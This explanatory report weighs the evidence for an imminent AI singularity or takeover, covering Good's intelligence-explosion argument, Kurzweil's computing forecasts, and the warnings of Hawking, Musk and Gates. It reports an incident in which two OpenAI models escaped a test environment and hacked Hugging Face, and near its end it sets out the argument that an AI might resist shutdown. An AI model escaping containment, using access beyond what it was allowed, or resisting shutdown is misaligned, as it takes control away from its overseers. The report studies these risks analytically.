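# Is an AI singularity or takeover near? The technical evidence on each side

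## What is being claimed, and what can be measured

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast for people to predict or steer. For decades the idea appeared mainly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were using the word to describe the present. In July, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that "we're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). A related fear is takeover, in which AI systems gain power that people cannot take back. Much of the debate about both goes back to a short argument from 1965.

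### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. His argument takes up a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
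3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. So that machine could design one better than itself.
5. The better machine is also a better designer, so it could improve on itself in turn, and so on. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good left the fourth step implicit, and the philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010). The reasoning through step 4 is hard to fault, provided that better machines are possible at all. Step 5 is the problem, because the first machine only has to beat human designers, which it does by definition, while the second has to beat the first at a job that may have become harder once the easy improvements are gone. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he offered no argument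 that a better designer always finds the next improvement, or finds it fast enough.

Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. It could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because more intelligent systems are not necessarily better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series is more intelligent than its maker, but the gains compound to only about 21% in total, so there is no intelligence explosion.

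The five steps also include no timescale. A chain of machines that each took thirty years to design a successor would satisfy all of them. Predicting a fast explosion takes a separate argument, and one possible argument is the one AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and AI systems do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers points out that this "speed explosion" is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, because machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. Physical limits would keep either one finite.

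Later writers have argued that the intelligence explosion Good thought would "unquestionably" follow depends on the returns to self-improvement. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much further improvement a machine gets from the intelligence it puts into improving itself, and described scenarios in which the process dies out, grows steadily or explodes. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, similarly use growth models to argue that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or a necessary input runs short. Good's argument therefore shows that an explosion is possible, but we need evidence to judge whether one is likely.

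### What "singularity" means

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, wrote in 1958 of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the term its modern sense. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine as his first use of it in print. In the text people usually cite, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point where "our models must be discarded" because minds more intelligent than ours have arrived, and not just because progress is fast. Besides AI, he allowed for computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain.

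The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) meant something broader in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. His Singularity is a period, not a point, in which technology changes so quickly that it irreversibly transforms human life, and people merge with their machines. He treats it as following a curve, which he extrapolates to arrive at dates.

That puts him at odds with Vinge. Yudkowsky (2007), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, sorted the field into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). The strong versions of these schools conflict, although the modest versions support one another. For example, anyone who predicts the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips assumes that smarter-than-human minds will neither break the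 trend nor make the future unpredictable.

Mathematicians use "singularity" differently, to mean a quantity reaching infinity at a finite date. This report calls that singular growth, and hardly anyone expects it literally. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would look almost vertical but "will still be finite". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of runaway growth, treats a singularity in a model as a sign that something outside the model must start to determine growth before that date.

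Current usage is looser than any of these. ABC News explained Altman's July remark as a claim that AI can now improve itself. In December, Altman used the word again on another podcast. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, described the singularity as the point where AI-driven change outpaces people's ability to follow it, while Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, wrote of AI advancing beyond human control and comprehension. These accounts variously describe a mechanism, a speed and a loss of control, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

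### Four separate claims

It helps to take the bundle apart. Someone who warns that the singularity is near may be claiming any or all of the following:

1. AI will surpass people. At the strong end this means superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task.
2. It will do so soon.
3. Progress will run away, as in Good's intelligence explosion.
4. People will lose control, in the worst case through a takeover.

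The second claim includes the first, but someone can accept the first without accepting the second. Chalmers did so in 2010. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, with smarter systems to follow, but said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

AI could also surpass people soon without a runaway feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a case in which AI tools make research ten times faster and the speed-up then stays at ten. A decade of ordinary progress would arrive every year, which could be dangerous, but the curve of progress would keep the same shape because the gains would not speed up research any further.

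A runaway without general superiority is a stranger but coherent possibility. AI systems might, at an ever-increasing rate, make their successors cheaper and faster to run, and still be mediocre at work that computing power alone does not improve.

Good treated control as a further question. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes the full sentence, but many later quotations omit the condition. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the outcome could be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. If that worked, there could be an explosion with people still in charge. Vinge did not believe it would work, and wrote that such a machine would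 no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

People can also lose control of AI systems that are not superintelligent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment during a test of their abilities, reached the open internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. According to ABC News, the models had singled out the company as a possible source of material for completing the test. OpenAI lost control of these particular models, but the incident was nowhere near a takeover.

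### How a frontier model is made

The systems at issue today are frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. Each is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turn an input into an output by arithmetic. Developers set the weights by training the network, not by hand. In the first stage, called pretraining, they give the network an enormous body of text and have it predict each next fragment of a word. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats over trillions of fragments.

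In the second stage, post-training, the developer rewards the behaviour it wants. People or other models rate the answers, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often check and reward them automatically. Much of the recent progress has come from automatic checking, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that performance will level off in fields where no such check exists. Because the developer shapes behaviour through rewards rather than writing it line by line, a model can end up pursuing goals that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment.

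A model by itself only produces output such as text. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own to finish a task. The model writes a command, such as "run this program" or "open this page". Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next command. The loop repeats until the task is finished or the model stops without finishing it.

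Agents matter to Good's argument because they can attempt much of the work of AI research, such as writing code, launching experiments and reading the results. People call this kind of process "recursive self-improvement", but they use the term in incompatible ways. A note from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sets out the definitions. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply the term to any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic use it only for AI that improves itself with no people involved.

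Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition. In the broad sense it has been under way for years, since AI already helps to write the code for new AI systems, but in the strict sense it has not begun while people still do part of the research. This report uses the broad sense, in which AI systems contribute to making more capable successors, at any speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the stronger possibility "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. They also distinguish what AI could do from what companies let it do, since regulation or slow adoption might keep people in their jobs even if AI could match human researchers at equal cost.

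### The measures

Seven terms recur in the evidence.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model |
| Algorithmic efficiency | How little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks; the score is usually the share that a model gets right |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% |
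| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | A single score for capability, which the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks |
| Elasticity | The percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% |
| Generation time | The time one AI system takes to produce an improved successor |

Developers can improve a model in two separate ways, by using more training compute or by using more efficient algorithms that get more out of the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 per year.

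A time horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The model itself may need minutes or days. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of task in the test, which are mostly routine professional work at a computer. This would not amount to superintelligence, because a system could reach it and still be slow to learn or uncreative.

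Intelligence has no natural unit, so the shape of a progress curve depends partly on the scale used. Suppose a chess program gains 100 points a year on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. Its progress is a straight line when plotted in Elo points, but exponential when plotted as the odds of beating a fixed opponent, which multiply by about 1.8 every year. Both plots are correct, so a chart that bends upward is weak evidence of runaway progress until someone explains why its scale is the right one.

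### Dates and thresholds

"Imminent" here means within about five years, or by the end of 2031. I give a number because writers on this subject differ widely over what counts as soon. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Those ranges are reasonable for a philosopher who wants a cautious premise, but they don't help anyone decide what to do this decade.

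A forecast needs a threshold as well as a date. I. J. Good gave both. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and by his demanding definition nobody did. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That window is still open, although people could disagree about what would count when a model beats experts at one task and fails at another.

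Altman's statements about the singularity cannot be tested. In July he said the world was in the singularity, but in December, Stanciuc reports, he said it was "on the eve" of it. No observation could show which remark was right, because he gave no threshold for either, and Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed threshold or set date.

A testable version would be that by the end of 2031, AI systems will be able to do all the research work at a leading AI company for no more than its human staff cost. Self-sustaining acceleration is testable only in principle. The direct test would be to hold researchers and computing power fixed and see whether progress still sped up, but real companies keep adding both. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies among the biggest unknowns, and the companies have most of the data needed to resolve it.

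## Kurzweil's case from the falling price of computing

Unlike Altman's remarks, Kurzweil's forecast includes dates, thresholds and arithmetic that anyone can check. He expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045, and he has kept both dates since 2005. Both predictions start from the observation that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown exponentially for about a century.

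### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays (electrically operated switches), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of these. On Kurzweil's plot, the improvement starts decades before the first chip and continues through each change of technology.

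His explanation, the law of accelerating returns, goes like this:

1. Each generation of a technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress speeds up.
2. As the technology gets cheaper and more useful, people put more resources into it, which speeds it up again.
3. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually runs out. As the limit approaches, researchers look harder for a replacement, and the replacement takes over.
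4. So the overall trend continues, even though every method behind it fails in the end.

Kurzweil expects the growth rate to increase because of step 2. In his 2001 data, the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. He calls this "double" exponential growth, and his 2045 date depends heavily on it.

He also applies the law to technology as a whole. If the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, he argues, the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years. But overall progress has no unit comparable to calculations per second per dollar. Economic productivity is one rough substitute, and its growth has slowed. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*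 (2025), an online newsletter essay, reports that US productivity grew by 112% between 1950 and 1984 but only 73% between 1985 and 2019. The broad version of the law is therefore much less well supported than the computing trend.

### The brain calculation and 2029

Kurzweil next estimates how much computing would match a brain. He takes a part of the nervous system whose function engineers can already reproduce, finds how much computing the reproduction needs, and scales that up to the whole brain.

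The roboticist Hans Moravec did this for the retina. Part of it detects edges and motion about ten million times a second, and a computer needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than that piece of tissue, so the whole brain would need about 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions per second. Kurzweil got the same figure from a model of how people locate sounds, and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. To be cautious, he settled on 10¹⁶.

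The three estimates agree well, but they all depend on the assumption that the rest of the brain works much like the parts engineers had managed to copy, which mostly handle sensation and movement. If reasoning or memory needs far more computing per gram than those parts do, all three estimates are too low.

*The Singularity Is Near* based its hardware date on computing power doubling about every year. Kurzweil's chart showed $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2025, and he moved this up to about 2020 by counting special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet. He expected software to take roughly a decade longer. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling about every year, so he thought researchers would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and could use its methods in AI. With both hardware and software ready, he predicted, a computer would pass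 the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Kurzweil's later data imply that $1,000 bought about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second in 2005. Reaching the brain estimate of 10¹⁶ takes a little under 20 doublings, so at one doubling a year, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing in 2025. The table shows how that date changes if the brain estimate is 100 times too high or too low, or if the doublings come more slowly.

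| Doubling time | Brain needs 10¹⁴ | Brain needs 10¹⁶ | Brain needs 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Kurzweil's forecast) | 2018 | 2025 | 2031 |
| 16 months (actual pace, 2005–2023) | 2022 | 2031 | 2040 |
| 2 years | 2031 | 2044 | 2058 |

An error of a factor of 100 in the estimate of the brain's capacity amounts to 6.6 doublings, so at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year it moves the date by less than seven years. This is a strength of the argument, because nobody knows that capacity to within a factor of ten. The doubling time matters far more. If it is two years instead of one, the middle estimate is 19 years later.

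### How he gets 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by a group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructs the rest of the calculation from the book:

1. Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each make 10²⁶ for all of humanity.
2. By the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy at least 10¹⁷, and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new hardware will then add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶, another humanity's worth.
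3. Kurzweil does not count this as the Singularity, because it does not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. Each year's new hardware will add 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. That is the Singularity.

Kurzweil gives no reason for choosing a factor of a billion, and AI Impacts finds it unclear why adding as much computing power as all human brains every year in the 2030s would not already be disruptive. The group also notes that he compares one year's production of hardware with the total stock of brains. This is a minor slip, since computers last only a few years.

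A bigger problem is that the 2045 date requires the doublings to keep getting faster, not just exponential growth to continue. Going from 10¹⁶ in 2025 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes 33 doublings in 20 years, or one every seven months. At a steady doubling every year, the same growth would take until 2058.

### What computing has done since 2005

The amount of computing a dollar buys has not doubled every year, at least on Kurzweil's own data, which run to 2023. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months. Yearly doubling would have given a factor of about 260,000.

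The latest machine on Kurzweil's chart performs 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, he told Science Friday in *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). For $1,000, that is 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, about a seventy-fifth of the brain estimate. Letters from Prometheus notes the same shortfall and identifies the machine as Google's TPU v5e. Because this chip is designed for AI, it should be compared with Kurzweil's 2020 date, which already took special-purpose chips into account. The essay also cites reviews in which volunteers found that his older predictions tended to come true later than he said.

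The shape of the curve matters even more for 2045. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that his data bent upward even on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. In the 2024 interview he called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". His endpoints of 1939 and 2023 give an average doubling time of about 19 months, so there has been a little acceleration, but far less than the 2045 calculation needs, which is a doubling every seven months. If the recent pace holds, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2045, one ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ he forecast, and won't buy 10²⁶ until the mid-2070s. Letters from Prometheus gives 10¹⁹ as the most one could hope for by 2045 and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ as much more likely. That range seems too pessimistic without a further argument, because even 10¹⁶ would mean doublings more than three years apart.

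### The same dates on a different basis

Kurzweil nonetheless still holds to 2029 and to a millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a September 2026 Hungarian news report from itmania.hu.

The calculation behind Kurzweil's 2029 prediction has changed. He told Science Friday that matching people takes "about a trillion calculations per second". That is a tenth of what he required in 2005 if he meant per dollar, the unit of the chart he was describing, or a ten-thousandth if he meant in total. Either way, the lower target makes up for some or all of the slower hardware.

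According to a review of his new book on the legal news site JD Supra (2024), Kurzweil counts an AI as human-level only when it matches the best experts in every field, which no single person has ever done. The reviewer thinks this high standard is why Kurzweil stayed with 2029 while Elon Musk and others named earlier years. According to the review, Kurzweil thought the models of 2024 still lacked enough memory for context, common sense, and a feel for social nuance such as tone of voice and humour.

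His forecast is slightly weaker than his definition. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'* quotes him as telling *The Guardian* that AI would match the most skilled people "in most respects" by 2029, though a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays or producing deep new philosophical insights, might take some years more. Because of these qualifications, people could easily disagree in 2029 about whether he was right.

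The basis for Kurzweil's 2045 date has changed. In 2005 he derived it from the amount of hardware the world would produce. According to JD Supra, his new book presents the Singularity mainly as people merging with AI, through microscopic robots that connect the brain to remote computers. He expects this only in the 2040s, partly because regulators may delay the devices. He may be right, but a century of computer prices provides little evidence of how soon doctors will be able to put robots in people's brains.

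The claim that AI will soon surpass people therefore rests on Kurzweil's 2029 date, which falls within the five-year window this report calls imminent. His date for the Singularity, as he defines it, falls well outside that window.

### Why a price trend is not a trend in ability

AI Impacts quotes Kurzweil calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and software "even more critical". He expected the largest supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010, nearly two decades before he expected any machine to match a person. So the date of human-level AI depends mostly on how long the software takes, and he offered no measured trend for software like the one for prices. AI Impacts notes that he argued software would develop fast but did not measure its progress in years or compare it with progress in hardware.

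A separate flaw in the idea of a sudden takeoff is that exponential growth has no "nearly vertical phase", which is how Kurzweil described the Singularity. If computing power doubles every year and is plotted from 2000 to 2030 on an ordinary scale, half of the total rise comes in the last year, so the line looks flat for two decades and then shoots up. If the plot is extended to 2045, everything before 2030 looks flat and the bend moves to around 2040, because its position depends on where the chart ends. Since 2^(t+15) = 2^15 × 2^t, moving 15 years along the curve multiplies the values by 2^15 but leaves the shape the same.

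Letters from Prometheus gives a real example, the number of computers connected to the internet. On an ordinary scale, the number seems to rise suddenly around 1993, but a logarithmic scale shows that it grew at a nearly constant rate throughout.

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the break exists only from the limited perspective of people today. This is a reasonable answer, because a steady exponential can still outpace people, and the moment when it did would matter to them. But the date of the break then depends on how fast people and institutions can adapt, which a chart of computer prices does not measure.

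### Allen's "complexity brake"

The best-known attack on the software half of the argument is *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in October 2011 by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming". They argued that human-level software requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that this kind of understanding does not accelerate. They had little to say against faster computers.

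Allen and Greaves argued that progress is slowed by a "complexity brake". As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance makes the next one harder rather than easier, as Kurzweil's law claims. They added that breakthroughs in fields like neuroscience arrive irregularly, so their timing is hard to predict.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides the argument into three routes to the software: understanding the brain, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045. Copying a brain still requires knowing how its parts behave, because a scan is of little use without that knowledge. He thought AI research was a long way from building an equivalent from scratch and was subject to the same brake.

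Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He began by complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. The exchange, which the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprinted at length, has three main points.

Allen had said that Kurzweil's "laws" would "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied that this confuses a particular method with the overall trend. Engineers did reach the limit of shrinking vacuum tubes, but transistors then took over. He compared the trend to the behaviour of a gas, which is predictable even though no single molecule is. The trend has weaker support than this comparison suggests. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of vast numbers of molecules, but nobody has derived the doubling time of computing, and the trend's five technologies give only four transitions to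 generalise from. The blog post contains a similar complaint, that Kurzweil treats past solutions as a guarantee that people will solve future problems.

Kurzweil's reply was stronger on the brain's complexity. Allen had argued that every neural structure is unique, but Kurzweil pointed out that the compressed genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, far too little to specify 100 trillion connections one by one. The brain must therefore repeat a limited number of patterns many times and fill in the rest by learning. This limits the size of the design, but even a short program can be very hard to discover, and Kurzweil conceded that the path from genome to brain "is not straightforward".

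Finally, he expected researchers to learn how the types of neuron work and how the larger modules connect, and AI developers to borrow the brain's methods. He denied proposing to simulate a brain neuron by neuron without understanding it. He added that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does the same things.

AI Impacts concluded that Allen's case could not settle the matter, because neither slow progress nor a large amount of remaining work shows that researchers will miss a particular date. Kurzweil's case could not settle it either, because neither man had a measure of how fast understanding was growing or how much of it AI needed.

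### What large-scale training bears out

Kurzweil's last remark proved more important than the rest of the exchange. Developers built today's frontier models by using fairly general learning methods with enormous amounts of computing and text. They did not work from a finished theory of cognition, and reverse-engineering the brain, Kurzweil's main route to the software, played little part. Allen's claim that capable software must wait for a deep understanding of the mind was therefore wrong for a wide range of abilities. Developers still understand much less about how their models work than Allen thought they would need to.

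This supports one part of Kurzweil's argument, that cheap computing can make up for missing insight. It also fits his point about the genome, since a fairly compact design can acquire most of its content by learning. In his 2005 book, he described training a speech recogniser this way, on thousands of hours of recordings.

The evidence does not support estimating AI's ability from the price of a $1,000 computer. At the pace of Kurzweil's chart, hardware would have become about 38 times cheaper between 2019 and 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for training 700-fold over the same years. Developers also spend far more than $1,000 on a model. Human-level AI could therefore arrive by 2029 even though hardware is behind Kurzweil's schedule, but the falling price of computing would be only a small part of the reason.

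## The warnings of Hawking, Gates and Musk about losing control

Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines and benefit. Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk are the best-known figures to warn instead that people may build machines they can't control. Their most famous statements date from May 2014 to January 2015, years before ChatGPT. The exact wording matters because newspapers and websites garbled several of these statements.

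### Hawking

In May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*, by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. *Transcendence*, a film about superhuman AI, was in cinemas, and the four argued that people should not dismiss the film's subject as science fiction.

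As evidence of rapid progress, they listed self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. None of these systems was close to superintelligence, and they didn't claim that any was. Their argument about the long run was theoretical. They wrote that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain, and that a machine that surpassed people could set off the intelligence explosion Good had described. It might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. AI's long-term impact would then depend on "whether it can be controlled at all".

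The article Hawking co-wrote says that dismissing the idea of highly intelligent machines could be "our worst mistake in history", though people often quote him as saying this about AI itself. The article gives no date for when such machines will arrive. It imagines an alien civilisation sending word that it will arrive "in a few decades", but it uses the comparison to complain that hardly anyone was preparing for AI.

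Hawking's most famous warning about AI comes from an interview in December 2014: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about the new software he used to speak. He thought the simple AI of the day was very useful, but he feared a machine that could match or surpass people, because it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" and people, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete". RNZ's *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014) includes the opening of that remark, "Once humans develop artificial intelligence", which makes it clearer that Hawking was describing the effects of something not yet invented.

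He cited no evidence beyond this reasoning and again gave no date. Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot and the optimist in the BBC's article, expected full AI within a few decades but thought people would "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time".

In an October 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, Hawking explained why a machine that outpaced people would harm them, which he had not done in either of his earlier warnings. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He credited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with the argument that a very intelligent system would seek survival and resources as a means to whatever goal it had. He also told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetimes.

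### Musk

On 24 October 2014, an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium asked Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, whether he planned to enter AI and whether the technology was close to ready. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, Musk said that if he "had to guess", AI was "probably" the biggest existential threat, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. He said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulation. He compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon, and said that this "doesn't work out".

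Transcripts differ slightly, and the one quoted by the Oxford Martin School, a research institute in Oxford, has "If I were to guess like" and "Didn't work out". Headlines changed the meaning more. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that Musk "says that AI is humanity's 'biggest existential threat'", omitting that he was guessing and had said "probably". Musk cited no evidence in his answer and didn't address the part of the question about timing.

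He did give a near date the next month, in a comment that soon disappeared from the website Edge. He wrote that the risk of something seriously dangerous happening was within five years, or "10 years at most". His evidence, which outsiders had no way to check, was the pace of work at companies such as DeepMind, a London AI laboratory in which he had invested.

Musk's recent statements are about the singularity. In February 2025 he posted on X, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity". In January 2026 he wrote "We have entered the Singularity", in reply to a software founder who had finished more coding projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" in July, in response to someone's list of recent AI advances, which included the break-in at Hugging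 Face by OpenAI's models.

Like Altman, Musk gave no threshold, so nobody can test the claims in his posts. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the July incident did not qualify, because the models were still working on a task people had given them, they could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

### Gates

Gates expressed his concern in a Reddit session in January 2015. Asked how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be, he replied, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* prints the whole answer. He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. They would be intelligent enough to worry about "a few decades after that", which is not a near date.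 He agreed with Musk "and some others" and didn't understand why some people were unconcerned, but he offered no evidence.

Latin Post's *Microsoft Founder Bill Gates Calls Artificial Intelligence One of Our Biggest Threats* (2015) combined this answer from Gates with Musk's remarks at MIT and attributed both to Gates. Anyone who quotes Gates as guessing that AI is "our biggest existential threat" may be repeating that mistake.

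Eric Horvitz, the research chief at Microsoft, which Gates co-founded, disagreed with him. The Robot Report noted that Horvitz said that same week that he "fundamentally" didn't think a loss of control was going to happen, because people would be "very proactive" about how they used AI. In an interview excerpted in the forum post *Bill Gates: problem of strong AI with conflicting goals*, Gates thought job losses could become a dramatic problem in 20 to 30 years and called strong AI, roughly AI with general human-level ability, the "longer-term problem".

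Gates's milder writing dates from 2023. That March, according to the forum summary *GatesNotes: The Age of AI has begun*, he thought the breakthroughs of the preceding months had not made the control problem more urgent. In July, he argued in *The risks of AI are real but manageable* that people had coped with cars, personal computers and the internet and could cope with AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity and take over the world.

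This is half right. Early in the post, Gates listed an AI that "wants to get rid of us" among the worries he thought people could deal with. But he limited the discussion to risks that were "already present or soon will be", such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and lost jobs. He left out AI that can learn any subject, whether it arrived "in a decade or a century". He asked what would happen if such an AI's goals conflicted with humanity's, but didn't answer. So the post contains almost no argument that people could control a superintelligence.

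By 2026 Gates had changed his mind about AI's likely impact and about slowing its development. In 2023 he had written that AI would change work as much as the introduction of the PC had. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, from late 2026, he called the comparison with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading" and predicted that AI would soon be substantially better than people at most tasks. He had opposed a temporary halt to new AI in 2023, but in August 2026 he wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, though he didn't expect one. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course.

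Even so, he does not predict an imminent takeover. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he considers people misusing AI, above all to make biological weapons, the "imminent risk" and loss of control the longer-term one. He does not think AI can yet seize computers and resist a shutdown. He also thinks a kill switch would not be enough, because catching human misuse requires records of what people are doing with the models.

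In December, Gates gave another reason to doubt that people could simply switch AI off. *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality* (Bragg, 2026) reports his view that society is coming to rely on AI to protect things like banks and power grids, so shutting it off could cut power to hospitals or disable a country's cyber defences. People could lose control of AI in this way even if it never resisted them.

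### Why a machine might resist being switched off

The classic argument is about machines that resist human control. Omohundro made it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Russell put it at the centre of *Human Compatible* (2019). Hawking credited Omohundro, Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter two months before his MIT talk, and the summary of Gates's March 2023 essay lists Bostrom's book among those that shaped his thinking. Their warnings were therefore not independent, because all three men were to a large extent passing on the same argument.

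It is known as the argument from instrumental goals, meaning goals that a system adopts as a means to something else. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. Suppose its goal is to win as many games as possible:

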